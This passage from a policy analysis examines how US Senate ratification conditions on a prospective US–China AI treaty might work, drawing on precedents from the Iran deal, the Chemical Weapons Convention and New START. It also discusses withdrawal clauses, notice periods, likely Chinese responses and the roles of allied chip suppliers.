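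Trump had campaigned against the deal. He made the certification in April and July 2017 but refused in October. His officials based the refusal on the clause about proportion, which concerns the merits of the deal rather than Iran's compliance. Trump also accused Iran of several violations, but the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was carrying out its commitments. Congress let the 60 days pass without restoring sanctions, so the refusal had no direct legal effect on the deal. Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, almost seven months after the refusal.

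The duty to certify may well have led Trump to leave the deal sooner. Every three months his administration had to state that the deal was vital to the country, and each statement made headlines. Once he had publicly refused to certify, staying in the deal unchanged became harder for him.

It is much less likely that he would have stayed without the duty. Other laws required him to renew the waivers that kept sanctions suspended, and he announced the exit four days before one of those deadlines. The waivers kept the United States in the deal, and the deadline would have given him the same occasion to leave. He could also have left on any other day, since no treaty bound him. The chemical weapons reports support this reading, because several presidents who wanted to stay in the convention have been unable to certify other countries' compliance, and none of them left over it.

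The wording of the law made Trump's refusal easier, because he could object to the bargain without showing that Iran had cheated. Senators who want an AI certification to depend on China's conduct should leave out any clause about whether the treaty is proportionate or vital. Opponents would have good reason to propose such a clause, and it would sound harmless.

If a president made an AI deal with China by executive agreement, Congress would probably demand a review like the one in the Iran law. Many supporters of the deal would probably join in, since 98 senators voted for the Iran law.

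### Three certifications for an AI treaty

No senator appears to have drafted a compliance certification for AI, but the precedents suggest some likely wordings. One would deal with China's data centres before the treaty took effect:

> Before depositing the instrument of ratification, the President shall certify that China has declared every data centre above the treaty's size threshold.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, resembles the MIRI draft and accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It gives countries 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find their large chip clusters and move them into declared sites, so China would not have to give anyone a list of its clusters before ratification. If China also refused to ratify until it had seen an American list, neither country could ratify first.

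The two governments could solve this by exchanging lists when they sign. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did so in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which came with a memorandum giving the numbers and locations of each side's missiles. The annotations to the If Anyone Builds It draft mention an older example, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which named the ships each country would scrap.

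It is harder for a president to certify that China has declared every site, because he cannot know that its declaration is complete. He could honestly certify that China had delivered the declaration and that American intelligence agencies knew of no site missing from it.

Another certification would recur:

> On January 1 of each year, the President shall certify that the United States has found no undeclared training run in China above the treaty's limit.

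This is weaker than certifying that China complies. A government that had barely looked could sign it truthfully. Its value depends on the chance that American monitoring would have caught a violation. If c is the chance that China cheats in a given year and d is the chance of detecting it, then the chance that China is complying, given that nobody has found a violation, is

(1 − c) / (1 − c × d)

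The formula ignores false alarms. Suppose a senator starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance of cheating:

| Chance of detecting a violation | Chance that China complies if nobody finds one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 98% |

A certification that China is complying should reassure a senator a great deal if monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting a violation, but hardly at all if the chance is 10%. In Condition 10 of the 1997 resolution, the U.S. Senate sensibly required both the president's certification and a report from the director of central intelligence on how confident the agencies were in each monitoring task. A president who had negotiated the treaty would be tempted to certify too readily, and a separate intelligence report would make that harder to hide.

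"Found" would also need a definition. Analysts might notice an unexplained surge in electricity use at a Chinese site and disagree for months about its cause. The president could almost never certify if any suspicion counted as a finding, but almost always could if only proof counted. The 1997 resolution used the phrase "persuasive information" and left it to the president to decide when he had it.

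Many senators would want to know about detection before they voted:

> Before depositing the instrument of ratification, the President shall certify that American intelligence agencies can detect an undeclared training run in China above the treaty's limit.

This repeats condition 33, but would be even harder to satisfy for AI. A ton of nerve agent would still be there to find after a year. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a little over two days, and the developer would then have a file that could be copied anywhere. In a year, the same cluster could carry out a run 158 times the ceiling. If the agencies had to catch each run in time to stop it, no president could certify that they would.

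The hidden data centre is a better thing to look for than the run. Its owner has to buy the chips, build or convert a site and supply it with power, which takes months and leaves traces. The condition could borrow from New START and ask for less than certainty:

> The President shall certify each year that American intelligence, together with the treaty's inspections, is sufficient to give timely warning of an undeclared data centre large enough to threaten national security.

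The government might be able to meet this requirement, depending on how well the inspection methods work and how much access the treaty gives. It leaves a lot to the president's judgement, so senators who distrusted him would ask for specific numbers of chips and months.

Under a testing treaty, the president could fairly easily certify that China had run the agreed tests on models it released, but could not as easily certify that it had reported every incident.

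### How often the president should certify

Each certification is another chance for the treaty to run into trouble. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance that all of them succeed is:

- quarterly: 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%
- yearly: 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%.

This comparison makes a strong case for yearly certification only if requiring certification more often raises the risk of failure. If the risk comes from events, such as an actual violation, then a quarterly certification covers a quarter of the time and should fail less often. With a failure rate of 1.3% per quarter, the quarterly schedule also succeeds about 77% of the time.

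Failures to certify are not independent either. Obama's administration made every certification on Iran, and Trump stopped making them in his first year. Suppose the president who signs an AI treaty will always certify, but there is a 30% chance that his successor opposes the treaty and refuses at the first opportunity. The certifications then have a 70% chance of surviving on any schedule, and a longer interval only delays the refusal by some months. A yearly schedule might not have delayed Trump's refusal at all. The Iran deal formally took effect in October 2015, so a certification due each year on that anniversary would first have reached him in October 2017, the month he refused.

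The 36% figure is therefore best read as a reason for caution about certifications that can fail by accident, for example because two agencies disagree about a satellite image or an inspector's visa arrives late. Requiring certification every quarter creates more chances for such accidents. Senators who want frequent information could copy the 1997 resolution, which combined four briefings a year with one certification.

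The consequences of a missing certification matter more than the schedule. Under the chemical weapons resolution, a missing certification for a country leads to a longer report, while under the Iran law it allowed a quick vote on ending the benefits. An AI condition that ended the treaty automatically would make the same 5% far more serious.

### Withdrawal clauses

Since the test ban of 1963, most arms control treaties have let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The country itself decides whether its interests are in danger. George W. Bush used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. He argued that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue" states, and did not rely on any Russian violation.

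Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit clauses of weapons and environmental treaties. None defined conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a country can leave early. Other parties sometimes dispute an exit. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United States still considers it bound.

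Some treaties have no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot leave one of these unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Finke would leave the clause out of an AI treaty if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The Senate would be very unlikely to consent to that, because senators who doubt China's good faith would want an exit because of China, whatever countries outside the treaty were doing.

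The If Anyone Builds It draft includes a supreme-interests clause but makes it almost useless. A withdrawing country must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either move all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad into approved hands or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other countries may still take "protective actions" against it, including sabotage and military strikes, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

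Requiring a country to give up its AI hardware when it withdraws makes sense, because otherwise it could start a dangerous training run the next day. But the United States would have to give up hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars to exercise a right that every earlier arms control treaty gave it without that condition. Senators would demand a reservation exempting the United States, and China would have to decide whether to accept a treaty that the United States could leave with its hardware intact.

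A time limit is another form of exit. Finke recommends that the treaty last five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on those terms, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Some senators would like an expiry date because the treaty could end without anyone having to accuse China of anything. They might also require the president to get their consent for an extension, which would again take 67 votes. But Finke notes that developers who expect the treaty to lapse can spend its last months preparing to scale up.

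### Who can take the United States out

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have since withdrawn from several treaties on their own authority.

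Congress tried to slow one of these exits, from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In late 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the administration to tell it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. On 22 May 2020 the Trump administration gave the other parties notice without waiting the 120 days. The Justice Department's lawyers argued that September that the law was unconstitutional. No court stopped the withdrawal, which took effect six months after the notice, and Joe Biden did not rejoin the treaty.

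An AI treaty would have the same weakness. Joining would require the votes of 67 senators, but a president could probably withdraw without the Senate's consent. A later president who wanted to rejoin might need 67 votes again.

Senators could try to prevent this with a condition or a law. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. An equivalent for AI might read:

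> The President shall not give notice of withdrawal from the treaty unless a majority of the Senate has approved it.

China would presumably welcome this, because it would make an American promise more reliable. The Democratic majority in the new Senate could add it without Republican votes. But some of the eleven Republicans needed for consent might then vote against the treaty, because a hawkish president could not leave it at will. A president might also ignore the clause, as the administration ignored the Open Skies law. When Clinton accepted the 28 conditions in 1997, he promised to implement them "without prejudice" to his constitutional authorities, which left him room to dispute later what the conditions could require.

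A president can also promise in advance to withdraw from a treaty under stated conditions. On the day of the vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Clinton wrote to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would withdraw if the convention led to the spread of chemical weapons. The letter won Lott's vote, according to The Independent. Clinton conceded very little, since he did not have to define "spread" and the promise could not bind his successors.

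### Automatic and discretionary triggers

Most withdrawal triggers leave the decision to the president. Some senators would prefer an automatic trigger, so that a president who liked the treaty could not overlook a violation. In October 2017, after Trump refused to certify the Iran deal, Bob Corker and Tom Cotton proposed that sanctions return automatically if Iran came within a year of being able to build a weapon. Congress never voted on the plan. Cotton is still in the Senate and is a leading supporter of chip controls, so a similar proposal for an AI treaty is plausible.

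An automatic trigger could make cheating less attractive, because China would know that it could not talk an American president into waiting. But the trigger works only if it is limited to clear and serious violations. If any violation of the If Anyone Builds It draft triggered withdrawal, a Chinese university that failed to register a cluster just over the 16-chip limit could end the treaty. So could a rogue company, or a third country that planted false evidence.

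Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has been met. If the president decides, he can avoid the result by not making the finding, so the trigger isn't really automatic. If an intelligence agency decides, its analysts would be determining whether the country keeps a major treaty, which might make them more cautious about what they report.

In 1997 the U.S. Senate used a device that falls between the two. In condition 7 it declared that the collapse of the Australia Group's export controls would be a "fundamental change in circumstances", which international law sometimes accepts as grounds for leaving a treaty. Senators could make the same declaration about a secret Chinese training run or a superintelligence project in a third country. The device may be weaker than it looks, because the Vienna Convention applies this rule only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and the Senate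 would have foreseen any event it described in advance. The declaration would still put political pressure on a president to act.

A graduated condition seems more workable than a single trigger:

> If the President determines that China has carried out a prohibited training run, he shall report to the Senate within 15 days and seek an immediate inspection. If China has not restored compliance within 90 days, the Senate shall vote on whether the United States should remain in the treaty.

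This shortens the one-year delay in condition 13, which would be far too long for AI. A president could still settle a small violation quietly by not calling it a violation.

### A four-month notice period

Finke proposes letting a country leave the treaty on four months' notice, a figure based on how long it takes to build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The parties need to be free of their own limits before it catches up. Citing the research group Epoch AI, he reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. Four months is fairly short compared with other agreements, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86.

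Finke's reasoning suits the case he designed it for, but it fits less well when the United States and China are worried about each other, because both already have large data centres. A country that left the treaty could resume training without building anything first, and its largest sites could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling within hours.

The greater danger is that one side exceeds the limits before the notice period ends. A country that has given notice is still bound by the limits, but it has less reason to respect them. Finke assumes that a violation would hurt a country mainly by damaging its reputation, and announcing withdrawal already does much of that damage. The table shows how much training a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do during notice periods of different lengths while the other side kept to the rules.

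| Notice period | Where it appears | Possible training run, as a multiple of the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, New START | 39 |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 52 |
| 6 months | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Open Skies | 78 |
| 12 months | If Anyone Builds It draft | 158 |

Even the shortest notice period is long enough for a training run far above the ceiling, so cutting the notice from four months to three would not remove the risk. Letting either country leave within days would create a different risk, because both would keep teams and data ready to start immediately, and each would be alarmed by the other's preparations.

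Longer notice has advantages when inspectors stay in place. The country that receives it has time to negotiate and to prepare lawfully for the end of the treaty by collecting data and arranging power supplies. Neither side then gains much from surprise. In 1993, for example, North Korea gave its first notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but after talks with the United States it suspended the withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect.

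Four months therefore looks reasonable if the inspections continue and the two countries freeze their computing capacity in the meantime. The treaty could provide for both:

> A party may withdraw on four months' notice. Until the notice expires, inspections shall continue at twice their normal rate, and neither party shall add chips to its data centres.

American companies would dislike the freeze, but it would bind Chinese companies too. The clause belongs in the treaty text, because a Senate condition could not impose the freeze in China.

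Senators would still object that the United States would have to obey the limits for four months after catching China in a violation. The usual remedy is to suspend the treaty first and withdraw afterwards. International law allows a party to a two-country treaty to suspend it in response to a material breach. In February 2019, Trump suspended American obligations under the 1987 missile treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal at the same time. If an AI treaty confirmed the right to suspend, the notice period would mainly apply to withdrawals where nobody had cheated, which are the cases Finke had in mind. That right would also give a president who wanted to leave quickly a reason to accuse China of a breach, so the treaty would need to require him to show his evidence to China and the Senate before suspending it.

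## Whether treaty partners would accept the conditions: past responses and China's stated positions

China would have to agree to any Senate condition that changed the treaty's obligations, but not to one that bound only the American president. Its leaders would read both kinds before ratifying and could respond with conditions of their own.

### When a partner has to agree

Justia's constitutional commentary *The Treaty Making Power* explains that a reservation often reopens the negotiation. In a two-country treaty, the reservation amounts to a counter-offer, and there is no treaty until the other country accepts it.

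The rules for larger treaties are looser. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States never ratified but mostly follows, each party usually decides for itself whether to accept a reservation. A party that doesn't object within a year is treated as having accepted it. But if the treaty creates an international organisation, its governing body normally has to accept the reservation. The MIRI draft creates an Executive Council, so a Senate reservation to that treaty might need the council's approval.

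A reservation that exempts the United States from a duty also releases the other party from that duty towards the United States. If senators used a reservation to keep Chinese inspectors away from American model weights, it would therefore also keep American inspectors away from Chinese weights, whether or not China asked for this.

A condition that binds only the president has no such effect, but partners may still respond. After the Senate consented to New START in December 2010, Russia's lower house, the Duma, delayed its vote until January to answer the American statements. It added Russian statements, including one on missile defence that contradicted the Senate's. Neither country required the other to accept its reading, and the treaty took effect in February 2011.

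### Five demands and how partners answered them

Partners have sometimes refused American terms outright, and sometimes accepted ones that looked worse.

| Agreement | What the American side added | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Court, 1926 | Five reservations, which every member had to accept in writing | Accepted most, questioned one | The United States never joined |
| Soviet trade agreement, 1974–75 | Emigration terms, in a law | Refused | The agreement never took effect |
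| START II, 1996–2002 | A Senate vote on a related missile defence agreement | The Duma made ratification depend on that agreement | The treaty never took effect |
| Panama Canal treaties, 1978 | A right to use force in Panama, softened a month later | Accepted | In force |
| Chile tax treaty, 2023 | Two reservations on recent American tax law | Accepted | In force |

In January 1926 the Senate agreed to join the World Court, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, but attached reservations. One would have stopped the court from giving an advisory opinion, without American consent, on any dispute in which the United States had or claimed an interest. The court's members met in Geneva that September and accepted most of the reservations, but wanted to discuss this one because it might give the United States a veto that they weren't sure they had themselves. President Calvin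 Coolidge would not take the matter back to the Senate. Diplomats worked out a compromise in 1929, but the Senate did not vote on it until 1935, when it fell seven votes short.

In 1972 the Nixon administration promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs in an executive agreement that needed a law to take effect. Congress passed the law in December 1974 but tied lower tariffs to freedom of emigration, chiefly for Soviet Jews, and a separate law capped new export credits at $300 million over four years. In January 1975 the Soviet government refused to bring the agreement into force and called the terms interference in its internal affairs. It had apparently been willing to let more people leave as long as nobody described this as a concession, but Henry Jackson, the senator behind the emigration terms, had publicly announced the informal assurances, and Moscow denied giving them.

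START II failed more slowly. The Senate consented in January 1996. The Duma did not approve the treaty until April 2000, and it barred the final exchange of documents until the United States had approved several agreements made in 1997, including one that added former Soviet states to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Senate had already made Bill Clinton promise to submit that agreement for a two-thirds vote, as a condition of its consent to a different treaty. Leading Republicans wanted to end the ABM Treaty, so Clinton never submitted the agreement. Russia abandoned START II in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

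Panama accepted a condition that looks harsher than any of these. To win the first of the two Senate votes on the canal treaties, Jimmy Carter agreed to a condition from Dennis DeConcini, an Arizona Democrat, that let the United States use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closed. The treaty passed with one vote to spare. Panamanians were furious, and their leader, Omar Torrijos, seemed ready to reject both treaties. Senate leaders then talked to Panama's representatives and attached a statement to the second treaty that the United States claimed no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. Panama ratified both treaties and added its own understanding citing the United Nations Charter.

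The United States and Chile signed a tax treaty in 2010. American tax law had changed by the time the Senate consented in June 2023, so the Senate added two reservations to fit the new law. Chile's congress had already approved the original text and had to vote again, and it approved the reservations within months.

### What separates the refusals from the acceptances

Whether a partner accepts a condition seems to depend on how much the deal is still worth with the condition attached, and on whether its leaders can avoid presenting the outcome at home as a defeat. An insult to sovereignty does not by itself explain a refusal, because Panama accepted a bigger one than the Soviet Union rejected. Panama was getting the canal, while the Soviet Union was getting lower tariffs and credits that Congress had just capped. The softening statement also gave Torrijos a way to avoid presenting the outcome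 as a defeat, whereas Jackson's announcement took that option away from the Soviet leaders.

Saving either the World Court protocol or START II would also have required another two-thirds vote in the Senate. Coolidge would not ask for one, and Clinton did not dare to. If a treaty partner rejects a reservation, the president has to win 67 votes again, perhaps from senators who liked the reservation. This may be the more reliable lesson, since it depends on American vote counts rather than on how a foreign government reacts.

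Five cases are too few to support a firm rule. The list probably overstates how often demands fail, because people remember these cases partly for their drama, while partners accept many technical reservations without anyone noticing. But presidents usually try to remove impossible demands before a vote, which may bias the list in the other direction. START II also faced other problems, including NATO enlargement and the war in Kosovo.

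Still, both demands that Moscow had to meet failed, and Moscow is the only partner on the list comparable to Beijing. New START did take effect, but the Senate's conditions on it bound only the American president.

### How exemptions spread

In 1946 the Senate accepted the jurisdiction of the new International Court of Justice but excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States", a phrase Tom Connally of Texas had proposed. France, Mexico and several other countries adopted similar exclusions. France then sued Norway over unpaid loans. Norway had no such exclusion but invoked France's, and in 1957 the court allowed this and dismissed the case.

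Other countries could imitate the 1998 chemical weapons law in the same way, because it lets the president decide for himself when an inspection threatens national security. Specialists warned at the time that other countries would copy the American exemptions, and some have since cited India's similar rule against sending samples abroad. India's rule is fairly weak evidence of copying, since any country with a chemical industry has its own reasons to keep samples at home. Shared wording, or a minister defending the rule by pointing to the American one, would be better evidence. The American right to refuse a challenge inspection is also untested, because no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

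### What China has said

#### Chip controls

Chinese officials treat chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back. On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law abroad, and accused the United States of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In September, the same ministry had accused Washington of "seeking to monopolize computing power", Common Dreams noted.

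Yet the meeting went ahead. Xi used it to call for closer coordination against AI safety risks, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). So a new chip restriction does not necessarily stop China from talking about AI. But China gives up very little by talking, and a treaty would require it to admit inspectors.

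#### Equal treatment

China's list of results from the September summit begins with an agreement to build its relationship with the United States on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Xi repeated the phrase in November. As a rough test for Senate conditions, China could defend a rule as reciprocal if it applied in both countries, but hardly if it applied only to China.

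China also expects concessions in return for its own. It has linked larger purchases of American farm products to tariff cuts by both sides, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

#### The United Nations and sovereignty

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed both respect for national sovereignty and the UN's role as the main channel for governing AI. On 16 November, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service).

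A treaty between two countries would fit poorly with this position, but the conflict need not rule one out. China might ask that other countries be allowed to join, or that the UN have a role in registering incidents. Either request would lose the treaty some Republican votes, since Republican senators are unlikely to be more welcoming to a UN body than Trump is.

#### The tone after each summit

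In September the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed. The ministry politely avoided agreeing to the term, and China might respond similarly to a Senate declaration that it disliked but did not have to accept. Two days later China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

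The United States and China scheduled their next round of AI talks for 27 November, as part of their trade consultations. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, names the lead officials as Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Both men also lead the trade talks, so they could exchange access to chips for inspections without involving another ministry, but a dispute over tariffs could also disrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce is due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

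#### Inspections

China has admitted inspectors before. It was an original party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has hosted hundreds of inspections, some at sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it voluntarily accepts IAEA inspections at facilities it has offered. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an additional protocol into force, though the protocol deals mainly with China's nuclear trade.

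China has never let anyone inspect its nuclear arsenal or accepted a numerical limit on it. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. China's record suggests it would admit inspectors to commercial sites under rules that applied to everyone, but offers no precedent for opening a military data centre. The 2024 suspension suggests an unrelated dispute could interrupt inspections at any time.

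### Whether a deal is possible at all

Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, told the BBC that an AI deal between the two countries would be "next to impossible". According to Common Dreams, he reasoned that both see AI as a core national security interest and would be very unlikely to cooperate in "taking things slower". This is a strong argument against a limits treaty but a much weaker one against a testing treaty, which would delay each country by no more than the time the tests take.

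Other commentators are less pessimistic, mostly because they propose something narrower. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, doubts that the politics will allow even a serious dialogue, but he published a plan for one, drafted with OpenAI's Astra model. It would cover only dangers neither country can handle alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation and engineered diseases, and neither side would have to give up legitimate security or economic interests. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is roughly the core of a testing treaty (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

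The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises in its full headline against counting the two leaders out.

The American elections may matter less to Beijing than to Washington. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that she did not expect major changes in how China assessed the United States. She thought a new Congress would add uncertainty, "but that uncertainty is not unlimited". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai thought Trump's approach to China had survived his party's losses. Neither was discussing a treaty, which would give the new Senate far more power over the outcome than ordinary diplomacy does.

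Even modest written agreements have been slow. After the September summit, China announced that the Chinese and American militaries would conclude a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times reported in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) that they had not finished it by early December, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Talks on AI have barely begun. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both thought minimal safeguards were a good thing, but when a reporter asked what those might be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

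### The projected conditions, one by one

No Chinese official appears to have commented on any of the conditions senators might attach. The ratings below are inferences from China's statements, its record and the earlier cases.

| Condition | Likely Chinese response |
|---|---|
| American spending on data centres, security and permits | Acceptable; China would do the same |
| Compensation for American companies after a leak | Acceptable |
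| Yearly certification of China's compliance | Acceptable, with public complaints |
| Senate approval before the United States withdraws | Acceptable, and probably welcome |
| No copying or removal of model weights | Acceptable if mutual |
| Right to reject individual inspectors | Acceptable if mutual |
| Secrecy for military and intelligence computing | Acceptable if mutual |
| Full list of data centres before ratification | Acceptable if both sides hand over lists together |
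| Right to keep all hardware after withdrawal | Acceptable if mutual |
| Ban on inspectors from "foreign adversaries" | Likely to end talks on a limits treaty |
| Yearly promise that chip controls are no weaker | Likely to end talks on a limits treaty |
| Demands about Taiwan or human rights | Likely to end talks on either treaty |

The yearly certification of compliance is among the conditions China is most likely to accept, because China is already subject to a similar one under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has stayed in that treaty even though the State Department has refused to certify its compliance. But if certification depended on information that only China had, such as the purpose of a particular building, China could block it by withholding that information.

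China's response to a search warrant condition is harder to predict. China has no formal say in how American judges apply the Fourth Amendment, but it might reasonably doubt an American promise of access if a judge could refuse a challenge inspection. The Chinese government, by contrast, could order a company to admit inspectors. If the Senate insisted on warrants based on criminal probable cause, China could pass a law giving its own officials an equivalent right to refuse inspections, which they could use without much evidence.

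Equal limits should be the easiest subject to agree on, since senators and Chinese diplomats both ask for equality, but they mean different things by it. For the Senate, equality would mean the same cap from the same date. China could argue that the same cap is unequal while export controls keep it from buying the best chips. It might ask for a larger allowance of slower chips, or for an end to the controls. China's resistance to losing its developing-country status after the Kigali vote suggests that agreement on a single cap would be difficult.

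#### Chip controls in the two treaties

China could probably accept a testing treaty that includes a clause on chip controls. It would give up very little by running common tests and reporting incidents, and it could sign while continuing to denounce the controls. In November, it denounced them in the same week that it talked about AI safety. The mildest wording, that the treaty creates no duty to relax controls, should not be hard for China to ignore.

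Under a limits treaty, however, China would agree to stop training larger models while it was behind in chips, and the American resolution would commit the United States to keeping it behind. This is much closer to the Soviet trade agreement than to the canal, because the condition would remove a large part of what China stood to gain. An exception that let the president suspend some controls while China complied would restore part of that gain.

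Negotiators might also try what worked with Panama and add a softening statement:

> Nothing in this treaty is intended to hinder either party's peaceful development of AI within the agreed limits.

Xi could quote that statement at home to defend the treaty, but China could also quote it against every chip control the United States kept. Senators might then respond with another clause like the Australia Group condition, which the statement was meant to soften. A version confined to the treaty's preamble, with no reference to trade, might be vague enough for both sides to accept.

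#### Unrelated demands

The Soviet case is the main reason human rights and Taiwan are at the bottom of the table. Congress might raise both with China in 2027, along with trade and Chinese investment, according to VOA. A senator who wanted to defeat an AI treaty could propose that the president first certify an improvement in Xinjiang, a region where the United States accuses China of mass abuses against Muslims. Many of the treaty's supporters would find it hard to vote against that. The Senate could instead pass it as a non-binding declaration, which China could object to but would not have to accept.

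Private understandings might achieve more on such subjects if everyone kept quiet about them. But few senators could then claim credit for a concession, and Jackson's announcement shows how strongly they are tempted to do so.

### Allies that make the tools or host the chips

A treaty cannot bind countries that have not joined it, but senators could write a condition that depends on them. For example, they could require the president to certify that Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment are as strict as American ones. The president could not make that certification without the two countries' help, though neither would have a legal say in the condition.

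Treaty partners do not sound willing to let Congress set their policy. In late November, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act and that the bill's restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced machines for printing chips and expects about a fifth of its sales this year to come from China. Servicing the machines it has already sold worldwide brings in more than a quarter of its revenue.

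Sjoerdsma also complained of a double standard, because the United States still allows some advanced chips to go to China while asking its allies for tighter controls. According to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed anyway, his government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union.

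The Netherlands accepts export controls in principle, and ASML is already subject to some; the dispute is over who sets them. The Australia Group condition of 1997 worked because members only had to assure the United States that they would keep controls they had already chosen. The Dutch might give a similar assurance about their current controls, but they would be much less likely to give one about controls that Congress had written for them.

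When the Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing in November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement that backed a UN role in governing military AI and called for continued dialogue on export controls, according to *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report by the Egyptian outlet El Balad that cites the South China Morning Post.

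Countries that host data centres would face different demands. The November rule requires American licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It also covers data centres that rent Chinese companies the computing power of more than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers.

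A limits treaty would require much more. Even if those 330 chips were no faster than H100s, they could reach the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about 17 hours and its ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> in about ten weeks. Hosts would have to admit inspectors to sites far too small to fall under the current rule. The treaty would also have to settle whether a training run by a Chinese company on rented chips in Malaysia counts as Chinese, Malaysian or both.

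Washington has leverage over these hosts because they want American chips. The nine countries that signed the supply-chain agreement in November presumably saw some advantage in cooperating with the United States. A senator could reasonably ask the president to certify that the main hosts had agreed to inspections before the treaty took effect. If the condition named the countries, however, each would gain a veto over the treaty. The same problem arose with the condition the Senate removed in 1997, which would have required North Korea and others to join the Chemical Weapons Convention first.

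### When two sets of exemptions meet

Each secrecy exemption looks reasonable on its own. Suppose the Senate forbids inspectors to take weights or training data out of the country, which rules out re-running samples of a training run on neutral ground, and China forbids foreign electronic devices in its data centres because it fears espionage. Each rule protects a real interest, and a treaty that applied both rules in both countries would be reciprocal.

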